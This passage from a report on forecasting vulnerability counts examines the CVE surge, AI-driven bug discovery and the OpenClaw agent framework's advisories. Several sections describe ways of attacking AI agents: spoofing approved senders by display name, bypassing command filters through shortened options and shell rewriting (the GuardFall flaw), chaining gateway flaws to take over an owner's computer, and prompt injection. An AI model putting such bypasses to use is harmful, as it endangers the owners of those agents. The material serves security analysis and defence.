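The mid-November count was still within FIRST's February interval, but the final total may not be. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities, counted 57,883 CVEs in the first eight months of the year. If CVE.ICU counts the same way, about 39,800 more appeared in the next 75 days, or 530 a day. At that pace, the total would pass the interval's upper limit of 117,673 shortly before Christmas. If CVE.ICU's count was instead close to 66,000 at the end of August, the pace was about 420 a day and the year would end almost exactly at the limit. A holiday slowdown could keep the total within the interval.

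If the total does end just inside the interval, the forecast will have succeeded, but with a very wide interval. Leverett said that the difference between preparing for 30,000 vulnerabilities and for 100,000 is "not merely operational, it's strategic", yet the interval runs from almost exactly 30,000 to well over 100,000. Two years are far too few to judge calibration, but both outcomes were at or near the top of the range, which suggests that FIRST's forecasts have been too low.

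Gamblin's revised projection came later and was more accurate than the February median. Unlike the February forecast, however, it had no interval, so readers could not tell how far off it might be.

CVE numbers are a poor guide to the total because organizations reserve them in blocks, and may leave some unused and hold others for flaws they haven't yet disclosed. On December 1, Network Incidents' *New network-gear CVEs, with fixed versions* listed CVE-2026-137285, but this doesn't show that 137,000 CVEs had appeared. The estimate based on the highest number doesn't solve this problem. With 100,000 published numbers, m/k is only about 1.4, so the formula returns almost exactly the highest number, which is at best an estimate of how many numbers exist, including the unused ones.

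The year in a CVE number can also differ from the year of publication. In an example from *Vulnerability Forecasting*, a 2019 number that is known to exist but not yet public has a 94 percent chance of being published in 2019 and about a 5 percent chance in 2020. A forecaster therefore has to state whether "the 2026 total" means numbers that begin with 2026 or records published in 2026.

### More cataloging and more searching

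FIRST's forecasters attribute the rise mainly to organizations cataloging more known flaws and AI tools finding more new ones.

Cataloging explains most of the early growth. Gamblin compared January to April 2026 with the same months of 2025. CVEs issued by GitHub's advisory service rose from 785 to 4,313, partly because GitHub was assigning CVE numbers to old advisories that lacked them. CVEs from VulnCheck, a security company that assigns numbers to flaws no other organization has claimed, rose from 26 to 837. Together they added more than 4,300 CVEs. Some other organizations issued fewer CVEs, including Patchstack, which reports flaws in WordPress plugins and whose count fell 43 percent.

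The evidence for AI was weaker in those months. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI models to search existing software for flaws, worked with Mozilla on Firefox. Mozilla fixed 22 vulnerabilities found by Anthropic's models in Firefox 148 and 271 bugs found by a newer model in Firefox 150. But Mozilla issued 176 CVEs from January to April, so many of those bugs must have shared a CVE number or received none. Gamblin estimated that AI-discovered flaws made up less than 1 percent of all CVEs.

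Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), an account of the June update, instead attributes the rise mostly to AI. That explanation doesn't fit Gamblin's figures through April, but it fits the following months better. Monthly totals roughly doubled over the year, although Gamblin had expected GitHub's growth to level off once it had worked through the old advisories. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, a data note for the research group Epoch AI, found that notable organizations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model. Assigning numbers to old open-source advisories is unlikely to explain such a jump.

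The size of AI's contribution is uncertain because CVE records don't reliably show which tools a finder used. By November 9, VulnCheck had credited 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, according to Cornelißen. That figure excludes CVEs that anyone else found with AI.

The number of people available to check and publish reports also limits the count. According to Help Net Security's summary, the June update warns that a dip in published CVEs often means that people were on vacation or ill. Maintainers are also changing their procedures. Since October 26, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public. Curl maintainer Daniel Stenberg attributed the change to a wave of reports, many from researchers using AI tools. More than 90 percent of curl's submissions in recent years were below high severity.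 Changes like this can affect how many reports become CVEs, and how quickly, even if the code stays the same.

### Why past counts missed the jump

Gamblin's revised projection used exponential smoothing, a standard way to forecast from past counts. In its simplest form, the forecast S for the next period is a weighted average of the latest count y and the previous forecast:

S(new) = αy + (1 − α)S(old)

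The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the forecast responds to new counts. If α is 0.3 and reports jump from a steady 4,000 a month to 10,000, the forecast is 5,800 after one month at the new level, 7,060 after two and 7,942 after three. It does not predict the jump, and it stays too low throughout the three months that follow. Fuller versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern, but they estimate both from past counts.

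The underlying problem is the assumption that search effort stays steady, which Ozment had already criticized in vulnerability discovery models. If a new tool makes searching five times as productive, reports can rise fivefold with no change in the software, and no one could have predicted the rise from the old counts. Gamblin expected AI-assisted auditing to become important in the second half of 2026, but the model had no input for it.

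A forecaster who refits a model during a surge can then make the opposite error and predict far too many reports. If code contains 10,000 hidden flaws and people find 1 percent of them a month, they report 100. A new tool that raises the share to 5 percent raises reports to 500. If no new flaws enter the code, about 2,900 remain two years later and reports are down to 146 a month. The 2026 counts show no such decline so far, and new code keeps adding flaws, but a forecaster can't assume that the autumn's pace is permanent.

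A model that included search effort, as the covariate models do, would have needed a forecast of that effort. In February 2026, forecasters would have had to predict what AI models released later that year could do and how many organizations would use them.

### TrendAI's projection for AI software

Girnus and colleagues made a narrower forecast of 2,800 to 3,600 AI-related CVEs in 2026, up from 2,130 in 2025. The forecast comes from a vendor that sells protection against such flaws, and it uses the vendor's own definition of "AI-related". Girnus and colleagues filtered CVE records by keyword, then used a language model to check which ones concerned AI systems. Just over half of the 6,086 flaws they found for 2018 to 2025 involve AI hardware, such as graphics chips, and its drivers. Only 363 fall under "agentic AI", the category closest to agent frameworks.

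The count depends heavily on how "AI-related" is defined. Cisco Talos' *Patch track repeat the 2025 CVE retrospective* used its own keyword list and found 330 AI-related CVEs in 2025, less than a sixth of TrendAI's number. Scoring the projection fairly requires a 2026 count made with TrendAI's method, because a count based on different keywords could make the projection look far too high or far too low.

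The total for all software allows an indirect check. AI-related flaws made up 4.42 percent of CVEs in TrendAI's data for 2025. The same share of the 97,664 CVEs published by mid-November would be about 4,300, well above the projected range. The share would have to fall below 3.7 percent for the projection to hold, but Girnus and colleagues suggested that it could rise above 5 percent. At 5 percent, the count would fall within their range only if the year's total were between 56,000 and 72,000. The projection is probably too low, for the same reason as FIRST's median. Because it has no stated probability, even an exact count wouldn't show whether it was well calibrated.

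The projection for agentic AI alone was 350 to 550, after a rise from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. The projection for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, was 180 to 280, up from 95. Both projections start from one year of rapid growth, which is little basis for estimating the next year's growth rate.

### One product compared with all of them

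Totals over many products are usually easier to forecast than the count for one, because unrelated surprises partly cancel out. Suppose that there are n products of equal size, that the typical error for each is a fraction c of its count, and that the errors have a correlation of ρ with one another. The typical error for the total, as a fraction of the total, is

c √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

If forecasts for 400 products are each typically off by 50 percent and their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), the total is typically off by only 2.5 percent. If ρ is 0.1, the total is typically off by 16 percent, and adding more products barely reduces the error. A surprise that affects all the products at once, such as a new search tool or a change in how GitHub assigns numbers, causes errors that don't cancel out. FIRST's small error in 2025 and large one in 2026 fit this pattern.

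Individual counts also vary much more than totals. Between early 2025 and early 2026, CVEs from the Linux kernel team rose by 27 percent, from Mozilla by 141 percent and from Chrome by 385 percent. Trend Micro reports that the total for the first half of 2026 was nearly 50 percent higher than the year before. In 2021, a security audit of Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow helped raise TrendAI's count of AI-related CVEs from 194 to 539, while the total for all software rose by 13 percent.

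Even the worldwide total is irregular over short periods. On March 25, 2026, 619 CVEs appeared, the highest daily count in Gamblin's data for January to April. Three organizations published 451 of them in batches. One auditor who publishes a month's findings together can change a single framework's count by a much larger proportion.

In a forecast for a single new framework, errors can't average out across many products, and surprises that affect all software still apply. Scaling down FIRST's total doesn't help, because nobody knows what share of it the framework will receive. The total can show that people are searching harder for vulnerabilities across the industry, which is a reason to raise a framework's forecast and widen its interval. Even with years of data on all software, FIRST gave a range from half its median to twice its median, and the 2026 total may still end above that range.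 A forecaster would need strong evidence to justify a narrower range for a single framework's first year.

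## What the advisory record of agent frameworks shows

An agent framework has no long vulnerability history like those of Windows or Firefox, and the nearest equivalent is the list of advisories its maintainers have published. OpenClaw's list reached 470 entries in under eleven weeks, which is enough to show what such a record contains and how much it depends on who was looking for vulnerabilities.

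### From Clawdbot to 470 advisories

Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. After a trademark dispute, it became Moltbot in January 2026 and then OpenClaw on January 29. Suwansathit and colleagues report that it gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of the last name change. Many security researchers therefore began examining it before the project had a mature process for handling their reports.

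The advisories date from January 31 to April 15, 2026, and came in three waves.

| Period | Days | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 46 | 247 | 5.4 |

The first wave of advisories came from a coordinated audit. The second began while developers were still merging fixes for the first. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the third to a better disclosure process and a wider group of researchers.

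No advisory in the collection is older than January 31, although the code had been public since November. The two months without advisories probably reflect the project's obscurity rather than a honeymoon effect. The first advisories appeared two days after the final renaming, when publicity was intense.

### Where the flaws were

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted the advisories by the part of OpenClaw they affect, once in February, when there were 190, and again in April.

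| Component | February | Share | April | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 21.1% | 121 | 25.7% |
| Messaging channels | 35 | 18.4% | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy | 46 | 24.2% | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | 40 | 21.1% | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox boundary | 17 | 8.9% | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 3.7% | 28 | 6.0% |
| The model's context window | 5 | 2.6% | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other | 0 | 0% | 6 | 1.3% |

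The command policy decides which shell commands may run without the owner's approval. Tool dispatch carries out the model's requests to use tools. The context window, which is all the text the model reads during a session, accounts for few advisories, partly because a maintainer can rarely patch how a model responds to hostile text.

In February, the command policy looked like the weakest part of OpenClaw. It then accounted for only 31 of the next 280 advisories (11 percent), compared with about 68 if its February share had held. Reviewers may have found most of the easy ways around the policy, or they may have moved on to the gateway and the channels. The counts alone can't show which, and the same is true when a logistic curve levels off.

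The six advisories under "other" concern the host computer's operating system, the connection to the model's provider, and messages between agents. These areas had no advisories in February, but that was not evidence that they were safe.

### One mistake, many advisories

OpenClaw lets an owner list the people whose messages the agent will obey. Each chat service identifies a sender by a permanent ID and by a display name or username, which the sender can usually change. Several of OpenClaw's connections to these services accepted a match on either. If an owner permitted "alice" on the chat service Nextcloud Talk, any other user of that server could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders.

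The connection to Telegram had a similar flaw. A Telegram user can give up a username, and whoever claimed it next would inherit the previous holder's access to the agent. The developers knew that the agent accepted messages from permitted usernames and had an automated test that confirmed it. When they fixed the flaw, they reversed the test to check that the agent refused such messages.

Suwansathit and colleagues trace 13 advisories to this mistake, across services including Google Chat, Discord, Matrix and Feishu. The developers had written each connection separately, with no shared code for checking identity, and one shared check would have prevented all 13.

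Deciding which advisories belong to a family takes judgment. One of the 13 advisories is about Apple's iMessage. Judging by its title, the flaw let approval for private chats carry over to group chats. Advisories for Signal, LINE and BlueBubbles describe much the same problem, so the iMessage advisory may belong to a second family.

The command policy also had a family of related bugs. It checked a command's text, but a shell can interpret that text in unexpected ways. In one case, the policy blocked a dangerous option by its full name, but the program also accepted a shortened form. Between February 22 and 24, developers fixed three such bypasses as separate bugs.

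If the 13 identity advisories count as one discovery, the 35 channel advisories in February become 23. Ozment grouped linked discoveries like these. How long such related advisories keep appearing depends on the fix. A shared identity check should stop these, whereas patching one connection at a time leaves the others open.

Restricting the count to severe flaws doesn't solve the problem. On the usual ten-point severity scale, the Nextcloud Talk flaw scored 9.3, which is critical, while the Telegram version scored 6.9 and the Matrix version 6.3, both medium. Ratings of individual flaws can also understate the effect of combining them. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three fixes in the gateway for flaws that they consider moderate or high in severity individually, but that together gave an attacker full control of the owner's computer. The attacker could make the agent connect to a server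 of the attacker's choosing, capture the access token it sent, and use the token to rewrite the list of approved commands.

### What users and developers reported

Advisories cover flaws that the project accepted as its own. Akhond and colleagues also studied user complaints. They gathered more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums between January and July 2026 and had two language models flag those that might concern security. Human reviewers kept 162 of the 1,218 posts that both models flagged. The researchers combined these with the 180 issues from OpenClaw's repository and labeled each report using a standard catalog of software weaknesses.

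Because one report can describe several weaknesses, the 162 posts received 329 labels and the 180 issues received 192, for a total of 521. Of these labels, 35.3 percent were for failures of access control, 18.4 percent for exposure of sensitive data, and 16.7 percent for injection, where untrusted input changes what the program does. Another 11.7 percent were for unsafe execution, such as running code from an untrusted plugin.

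These shares are grouped by type of weakness and the advisory table by component, so they can't be compared line by line. In both, the main problem is deciding who may do what. The gateway and the channels, which make many of those decisions, were the components most affected by the advisories.

The largest difference is in how people had set up and used their agents. Reddit users described gateways left open to the internet, passwords stored in plain text, and sandboxes switched off. An advisory would rarely cover these problems, because the owner has to fix them by changing a setting and the developers may have nothing to patch. Yet an attacker can use an open gateway as readily as a coding error, so an incident forecast based only on advisories would miss this risk. Other complaints involved no attacker. One user's agent got stuck in a loop overnight and used about two million tokens,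 the units of text for which model providers charge.

The 162 posts are probably an undercount. Akhond and colleagues checked about 500 of the nearly 24,000 posts that the filters had rejected and found none relevant. By the standard calculation, the filters could still have missed roughly 140 relevant posts. Posts can also repeat each other, since many people may discuss the same news story.

### Advisories without CVE numbers

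A maintainer can publish a GitHub advisory without approval, but a CVE number must come from an authorized organization, which takes extra paperwork and time. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026), an article for the security company Socket, describes what happened when OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories within three weeks.

VulnCheck found 170 OpenClaw advisories without a CVE number. Before trying to claim them, it wrote to two of OpenClaw's maintainers. One did not reply, and the other answered, "GHSA's [GitHub advisories] are fine at this stage, thanks". VulnCheck then asked to claim all 170 through "dibs", an informal system that organizations use to avoid numbering the same flaw twice. MITRE refused the bulk request because dibs applies to a particular vulnerability, not to everything from one supplier.

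VulnCheck could still assign numbers individually. For example, it reserved CVE-2026-28464 on February 27 and published it on March 5 (GCVE, 2026).

The episode led Jerry Gamblin, who also works on FIRST's forecasts, to build a public tracker. On March 11, *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026) listed 81 CVEs. Gooding had counted 255 advisories on the project's own page the day before, so only about a third had a CVE number. About 45 of the 255 were not yet in GitHub's central database. OpenClaw therefore had 81 reported flaws by the tracker's CVE count, roughly 210 by GitHub's database and 255 by the project's own page.

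Gooding notes that most companies' scanning tools rely on CVE numbers, so they may miss a flaw without one. GitHub's alerts can also miss flaws, because they cover only advisories that GitHub's staff have reviewed. A 2026 study that Gooding cites found that the staff had reviewed about 8 percent of more than 288,000 advisories.

The dates are as unreliable as the totals. Of the 81 CVEs, 46 appeared on March 5 and another 23 on February 19, so a weekly chart would show two large spikes caused by batch publication. More than 70 entries in GitHub's database are dated March 3, including one for the shortened-option flaw, whose CVE had appeared on February 27. GitHub can also publish first. OSV's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2* (2026) records an OpenClaw flaw that had a GitHub advisory on April 3 but did not reach the US National Vulnerability Database until April 28.

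Some flaws appear twice in the advisory record. GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026) describes an OpenClaw advisory of March 31 about a flaw in setting up a remote connection. A second advisory for the same flaw appeared on April 24, and GitLab's *GHSA-gv2f-q4wp-fvh5* (2026) marks it as a withdrawn duplicate. A count made in late April would have included both advisories.

Renaming the project also complicated the count. In the tracker's list, four of the 81 CVE records still give the product's name as Clawdbot, and three name only a single plugin. Search terms can change the count much more. In early June 2026, the vulnerability aggregator Radical Notion listed 680 CVEs under the vendor name "openclaw", including those for related products such as a Windows companion program. Its page *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities* listed 401 for the main software package.

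A forecaster can't use a fixed ratio to convert advisories into CVEs, because the ratio changes. In March, OpenClaw had about one CVE for every three advisories. By June, even the smaller CVE count was close to April's total of 470 advisories. A curve of OpenClaw's CVEs would therefore rise steeply in the spring, partly because flaws that were already public were receiving CVE numbers. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that GitHub's own output of CVEs also changes, growing by 35 percent in 2025 while the whole CVE list grew by 21 percent.

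### Other frameworks

OpenClaw's total was exceptional even among AI projects. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models. They found 226 advisories, about 17 a month, affecting 84 packages built around such models. OpenClaw alone received more than twice that total in 75 days.

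Most of the flaws were familiar kinds, such as letting outside input run as code or as a shell command. Shifat and colleagues also examined a random sample of 100 advisories and judged that prompt injection played a part in 18. The standard fields of an advisory don't record whether prompt injection was involved. For example, an advisory may correctly list a flaw as "code injection" without showing that the hostile code arrives through a model's output. A forecaster who wants to separate attacks on the model from attacks on the code therefore has to read each description.

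Advisories about AI tools became more frequent in 2026. *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, by Beatriz Costa of the security company Safety, analyzes all 1,352 GitHub-reviewed advisories published for Python packages from January to June. Of these, 347 concerned AI tools, an average of 58 a month, and their share rose from 16 percent in January to 34 percent in June. In the earlier period, Shifat and colleagues found 162 Python advisories that mentioned language models, or about 12 a month. The two studies chose packages differently, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly fivefold difference.

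The agent framework PraisonAI accounted for 120 of the 347 advisories. GitHub's database dates 38 of these to June 18. Many of the write-ups follow the same pattern, tracing hostile input line by line through the code to the point where it does harm. Costa concludes that somebody audited the project systematically, but could not determine whether they used AI.

Without PraisonAI, the monthly number of AI advisories still rose from 16 in January to 47 in June, across 20 projects, so the audit inflated the total but did not cause the rise. A forecast for PraisonAI alone, however, depends almost entirely on the audit. A forecaster working on June 17 could not have predicted the next day's 38 advisories, and one who started on June 19 might have mistaken them for a new normal rate.

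LangChain, an older and widely used family of libraries for building agents, received six advisories in the same half-year, one-twentieth of PraisonAI's 120. Costa rejects using such counts to judge how flawed a framework is, and notes that PraisonAI had released a fix for every one of its advisories. The figures cover only Python packages, so they omit JavaScript frameworks such as OpenClaw and Flowise.

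Costa found that 20 percent of the AI advisories had no CVE number, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Safety sells a database that includes such advisories, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them, but anyone can check the count against public records.

An automated audit can now produce a cluster like PraisonAI's quickly. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that maps how an agent's parts connect, looks for routes from outside input to dangerous operations, and then tries each route on a running copy of the agent. The tool examined five popular coding agents in an average of 40 minutes each and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which have CVE numbers so far.

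The researchers also compared three tools on Langflow, a program for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Their own tool found 11 vulnerabilities, an earlier one found 3 and another found none. Langflow's code was the same in each case, so the whole difference came from the search. The researchers were evaluating their own tool, but even a smaller gap would show that the number of vulnerabilities found depends on the search method.

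### A weakness that ten tools share

A survey by the security company Adversa AI suggests that different agent frameworks often have related flaws. Pooling data from several frameworks, as a forecaster with little data on one might do, would then work less well than if their flaws were unrelated.

SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes a weakness that Adversa AI named GuardFall. Many agents check each shell command against a list of dangerous patterns before running it. They check the command as written, but the Bash shell rewrites commands before executing them, so a command that looks harmless can become destructive. Adversa AI found five classes of bypass. Of the 11 tools tested, only Continue blocked every bypass. Security Affairs' *GuardFall Flaw Hits 10 of 11 Popular Open-Source AI Agents* names the other ten, which include Aider,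 Cline, Goose, OpenHands and Open Interpreter.

OpenClaw was not among the 11, but its command policy rested on the same idea and failed for the same reason.

The failures in ten of the eleven tools could be unconnected. If each team had independently had a 90 percent chance of making the mistake, ten or more would have made it about 70 percent of the time. The better evidence for a connection is that the tools share a convention, matching commands by their text, which fails in the same way wherever developers adopt it. An attacker or researcher who learns a bypass on one tool can try it on the others the same day, so a single discovery by a researcher may produce advisories in many projects within a week.

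Pooling ten frameworks therefore provides less information than ten independent histories would. For the same reason, a new framework can inherit a known weakness at release even if it shares no code with older ones. A forecaster can check for this by examining how the new framework filters commands and identifies senders, which may be more informative than its first month of advisories.

### Flaws, attention or willingness to publish

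The number of advisories in a period is roughly the product of three quantities: the number of flaws present, the share that people find and report, and the share of those reports that the project publishes. If one framework has 300 flaws, an audit finds and reports half of them, and the maintainers publish 80 percent of the reports, it will have 120 advisories. If another has 1,000 flaws, but reviewers find and report only 1 percent and the maintainers publish 60 percent of those reports, it will have six. These invented figures reproduce the gap between PraisonAI and LangChain, even though the framework with six advisories has more than three times as many flaws.

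Most advisories seem to describe real flaws. Costa examined the records of 261 advisories for seven heavily affected AI packages and found that 250 named a version with a fix. Only five had no fixed version, no link to a code change and no notice from the vendor, and those five also looked legitimate on a closer reading. Costa did not try to reproduce the attacks. A long list of advisories is therefore good evidence that a framework had many flaws, but a short one is only weak evidence that it didn't.

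Changes in the attention a project receives explain most of the movement in its advisory rate over weeks and months. OpenClaw's rate tripled in the second half of February and then fell by more than half, but the number of flaws in its code probably didn't change that way. Popular projects also attract repeated audits. Four of the five agents that Lv and colleagues examined are also among the ten that Adversa AI covered.

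Maintainers' willingness to publish matters most in comparisons between projects. Openwall (2026) relays figures from Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 open-source projects by May 22. Anthropic knew of fixes for 97. Of these, 88 had a CVE or a GitHub advisory, and in other cases the maintainers had released a fix without publishing anything. The public record may therefore omit about one in eleven fixed flaws. It omits a far larger share of unfixed flaws, which outnumbered the fixed ones here by about fifteen to one.

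OpenClaw, by contrast, publishes advisories for problems that many projects would fix without one. One advisory, with a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, concerns a script that only the project's own contributors run. Another, rated high in GitHub's database, concerns files used for testing. A buyer who preferred the framework with fewer advisories would penalize OpenClaw for this openness.

Maintainers can still use the count to plan their work. Adopters comparing frameworks would get a better measure from the number of confirmed flaws that the same audit finds in each one, whether or not the maintainers publish them. The audit by Lv and colleagues, which averaged 8.8 confirmed flaws per agent, shows that such testing is now practical before a framework's release. Using the same audit would hold search effort constant, but it would compare the frameworks only on the kinds of flaw that the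 tool can find.

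## A trial forecast from OpenClaw's first advisories

OpenClaw has enough advisories to try the models on a real agent framework. The forecasts below are this report's own calculations from published counts. They cover only reported flaws, so even a perfect forecast would not show how many attacks occur.

Day 1 is January 31, 2026, the date of the earliest advisory that Suwansathit and colleagues collected. Their totals are 73 advisories by day 17 (February 16), 223 by day 29 (February 28) and 470 by day 75 (April 15). The trial uses the first 29 days to predict the number of advisories in the next 46, which was 247. Because the outcome is already known, this is a weaker test than a forecast published in advance.

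### A constant rate

The simplest forecast is that advisories will keep arriving at their average pace so far. That pace was 223 advisories in 29 days, or 7.7 a day, which gives 354 over the next 46 days. This forecast is 43 percent higher than the actual count.

In a Poisson process with a known rate, the variance of a count equals its mean. Here the forecaster also has to estimate the rate from a short history. If μ is the forecast, t the days of history and s the days ahead, the variance of the forecast error is approximately

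μ(1 + s/t) = 354 × (1 + 46/29) = 915

The standard deviation is about 30, and the 95 percent interval runs from 294 to 413. The actual count was 247, well below the interval.

The forecast depends heavily on its date, because February 28 was the last day of OpenClaw's busiest wave of advisories. Two other counts allow the same calculation from later dates. Gooding found 255 advisories on the project's page on March 10 (day 39). In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all 602 advisories the project had published by May 15 (day 105).

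| Forecast made | Period forecast | Forecast | 95% Poisson interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 16 | To April 15 | 249 | 184–314 | 397 |
| February 28 | To April 15 | 354 | 294–413 | 247 |
| March 10 | To April 15 | 235 | 194–277 | 215 |
| April 15 | To May 15 | 188 | 156–220 | 132 |

The forecast from March 10 was off by only 9 percent, but the actual count fell outside the interval for the other three. Three misses in four is far too many for a 95 percent interval, even though the first three periods overlap and so the four tests are not independent. A straight line was the best short-range model for young browser releases, but it seems much less dependable here.

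### Curves that bend

On February 28, a forecaster would have seen advisories speeding up, from 4.3 a day in the first wave to 12.5 in the second. Rescorla's quadratic can follow that acceleration. The curve through the first two totals is

y = 0.283t² − 0.516t

The curve gives about 1,550 advisories by April 15, more than three times the actual 470. It also implies that the project would be publishing 42 a day by then.

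The exponential model has the opposite problem because its discovery rate can only fall. Its cumulative total can grow no faster than a straight line from zero, so the total at day 29 can be at most 29/17, or about 1.7, times the total at day 17. The actual ratio was 3.1. A curve-fitting program that allows negative constants will still find an exact solution, but with a starting stock of about minus 28 flaws and a forecast of more than 8,000 advisories by April 15.

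Two totals aren't enough to determine the logistic model's ceiling. The curve through the first two totals gives 250 advisories by April 15 if the ceiling is 250, and about 3,960 if the ceiling is 5,000.

### The logistic ceiling

Adding the April 15 total determines the three constants. In the notation used earlier, the ceiling B is 471.2, AB is 0.132 and BC is 51.8. The curve passes exactly through all three totals and is steepest around day 30. OpenClaw already had 470 advisories on April 15, so the model implies that the project would only ever publish one more.

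OpenClaw published 132 more advisories in the next 30 days. The total of 602 exceeded the ceiling of 471 by 131, or 28 percent. For those 30 days, the constant rate in the table gave 188 advisories, which was 56 too many, and the average pace since March 1 would have given 161, which was 29 too many. Both were much closer than the logistic forecast of one advisory.

Duplicate entries are too few to explain the difference. In a list of 100 OpenClaw entries from the security company Corgea, eight are labeled "Duplicate Advisory". Removing 8 percent of the 602 would leave about 554, still far above the ceiling.

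The curve was also wrong between the points it passed through. It gives 364 advisories by March 10, when the project's page listed 255.

Refitting doesn't make the ceiling more trustworthy. A logistic curve through the totals for February 28, April 15 and May 15 has a ceiling of about 744, so one more month of data raises the estimate by more than half. The new curve also gives a total of 171 advisories for February 16, when the actual total was 73.

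Later counts don't show whether the forecast of 744 will prove accurate. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports 629 OpenClaw advisories on September 23, but it includes only those that GitHub's staff had reviewed, so its figure can't extend the series. New flaws were still being found. The security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 more vulnerabilities in an AI-assisted audit, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a summary of the project's own announcement. Those vulnerabilities were in private advisories, so a count of public advisories would omit them until the project published them.

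### A finer series

The available sources support only a rough series, though a complete daily record would allow a better test. Zhang and colleagues recovered vulnerable code for 446 of the 602 advisories. Of these, 229 dated from before April 1 and 217 from April 1 or later. If the other 156 were split in the same proportion, OpenClaw had about 309 advisories by the end of March.

| Period | Days | Advisories | Average per day |
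|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 17 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 12 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to 10 | 10 | 32 | 3.2 |
| March 11 to 31 | 21 | about 54 | 2.6 |
| April 1 to 15 | 15 | about 161 | 10.7 |
| April 16 to May 15 | 30 | 132 | 4.4 |

The two estimated rows depend on the assumption about missing advisories. Without it, the total at the end of March could be anywhere from 255 to 385, and the average for early April could be 5.7 to 14.3 a day.

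On the central estimate, advisories came in two bursts separated by a lull. None of the models can produce that pattern, because a constant rate has no bursts, the quadratic and exponential curves bend in only one direction, and the logistic curve's rate peaks only once. The rate quadrupled just after the end of March, when a forecaster might reasonably have concluded that the flaws were running out.

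The counting rule can hide or create such bursts. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, describes nine new entries in security trackers between March 18 and 21 as a burst. This was well above the trackers' average rate, since they listed a little over 100 advisories in five months. By the estimate above, the same days fell in the quietest period of the spring on the project's own page. Batch publication probably continued into the summer, since GitLab's *GHSA-xww8-gqvh-92x9* (2026) and *GHSA-mhq8-78pj-5j79* (2026) describe separate flaws but are both dated July 2.

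### Starting the clock in November

OpenClaw's code had been public since November 2025, so a forecaster could also count days from its release. Suwansathit and colleagues give only the month of release. If it was released on November 15, February 28 becomes day 106 instead of day 29. The average pace then falls to 2.1 advisories a day, and the forecast for the next 46 days falls from 354 to 97. Other release dates in November give forecasts between 85 and 113.

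The actual count of 247 is about midway between the two forecasts, and neither Poisson interval contains it. Counting from January 31 gives an interval of 294 to 413, and counting from November gives 74 to 120. The start date therefore matters far more than the random variation that the intervals measure. Starting in January means assuming that February's publicity will continue, while starting in November means treating December, when OpenClaw was obscure, as equally relevant to the spring.

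With the earlier start, the quadratic still overshoots, predicting about 1,090 advisories by April 15. To curve sharply enough, it also has to pass through roughly minus 209 advisories in late December.

Moving the start date doesn't change the logistic forecast. It multiplies the exponential term by a constant, which a different value of C cancels exactly, so the ceiling remains 471. The forecast is equally wrong from either start date, so its stability is not evidence of accuracy.

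### Allowing for clusters

The Poisson intervals are too narrow partly because advisories arrive in clusters. The usual repair is the gamma-Poisson model, also called the negative binomial. It treats each day's count as Poisson, but lets the underlying rate vary from day to day according to a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities. If the average count is μ, the variance is

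μ + μ²/r

The constant r measures how steady the rate is. When r is very large, the second term disappears and the model becomes an ordinary Poisson process. When r is small, quiet days and very busy days are both common.

The *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* gives dates for the 45 advisories that GitHub's central database did not yet include. From February 23 to 28, the daily counts were 3, 8, 5, 15, 0 and 0. They average 5.2 and have a variance of 32.6, more than six times what a Poisson process would give. Solving

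32.6 = 5.2 + 5.2²/r

gives an r of about 1. With that value, 16 percent of days have no advisories and 7 percent have 15 or more. Under a Poisson process with the same average, an empty day would happen about once in 170 days and a day with 15 or more about once in 3,000.

For all advisories, the average through February 28 was 7.7 a day. With r = 1, the daily variance is 7.7 + 7.7², or about 67, which is 8.7 times the Poisson variance. The interval therefore widens by a factor of √8.7, or nearly three. The forecast for the next 46 days is still 354, but the 95 percent interval now runs from about 180 to 530, which includes the actual count of 247.

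With the same correction, the range of each of the four forecasts in the first table would have included the actual outcome, although the February 16 forecast would have done so by only two advisories. This makes the method look slightly better than it was, because the late February data used to estimate r did not exist on February 16. The estimate of r is also fragile, because it comes from six days and 31 advisories that may have been more bunched than the rest.

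A maintainer would plan for 4 to 11 advisories a day with the gamma-Poisson interval, instead of 6 to 9 with the Poisson interval. The wider range is less precise but still useful for deciding how many people to keep available.

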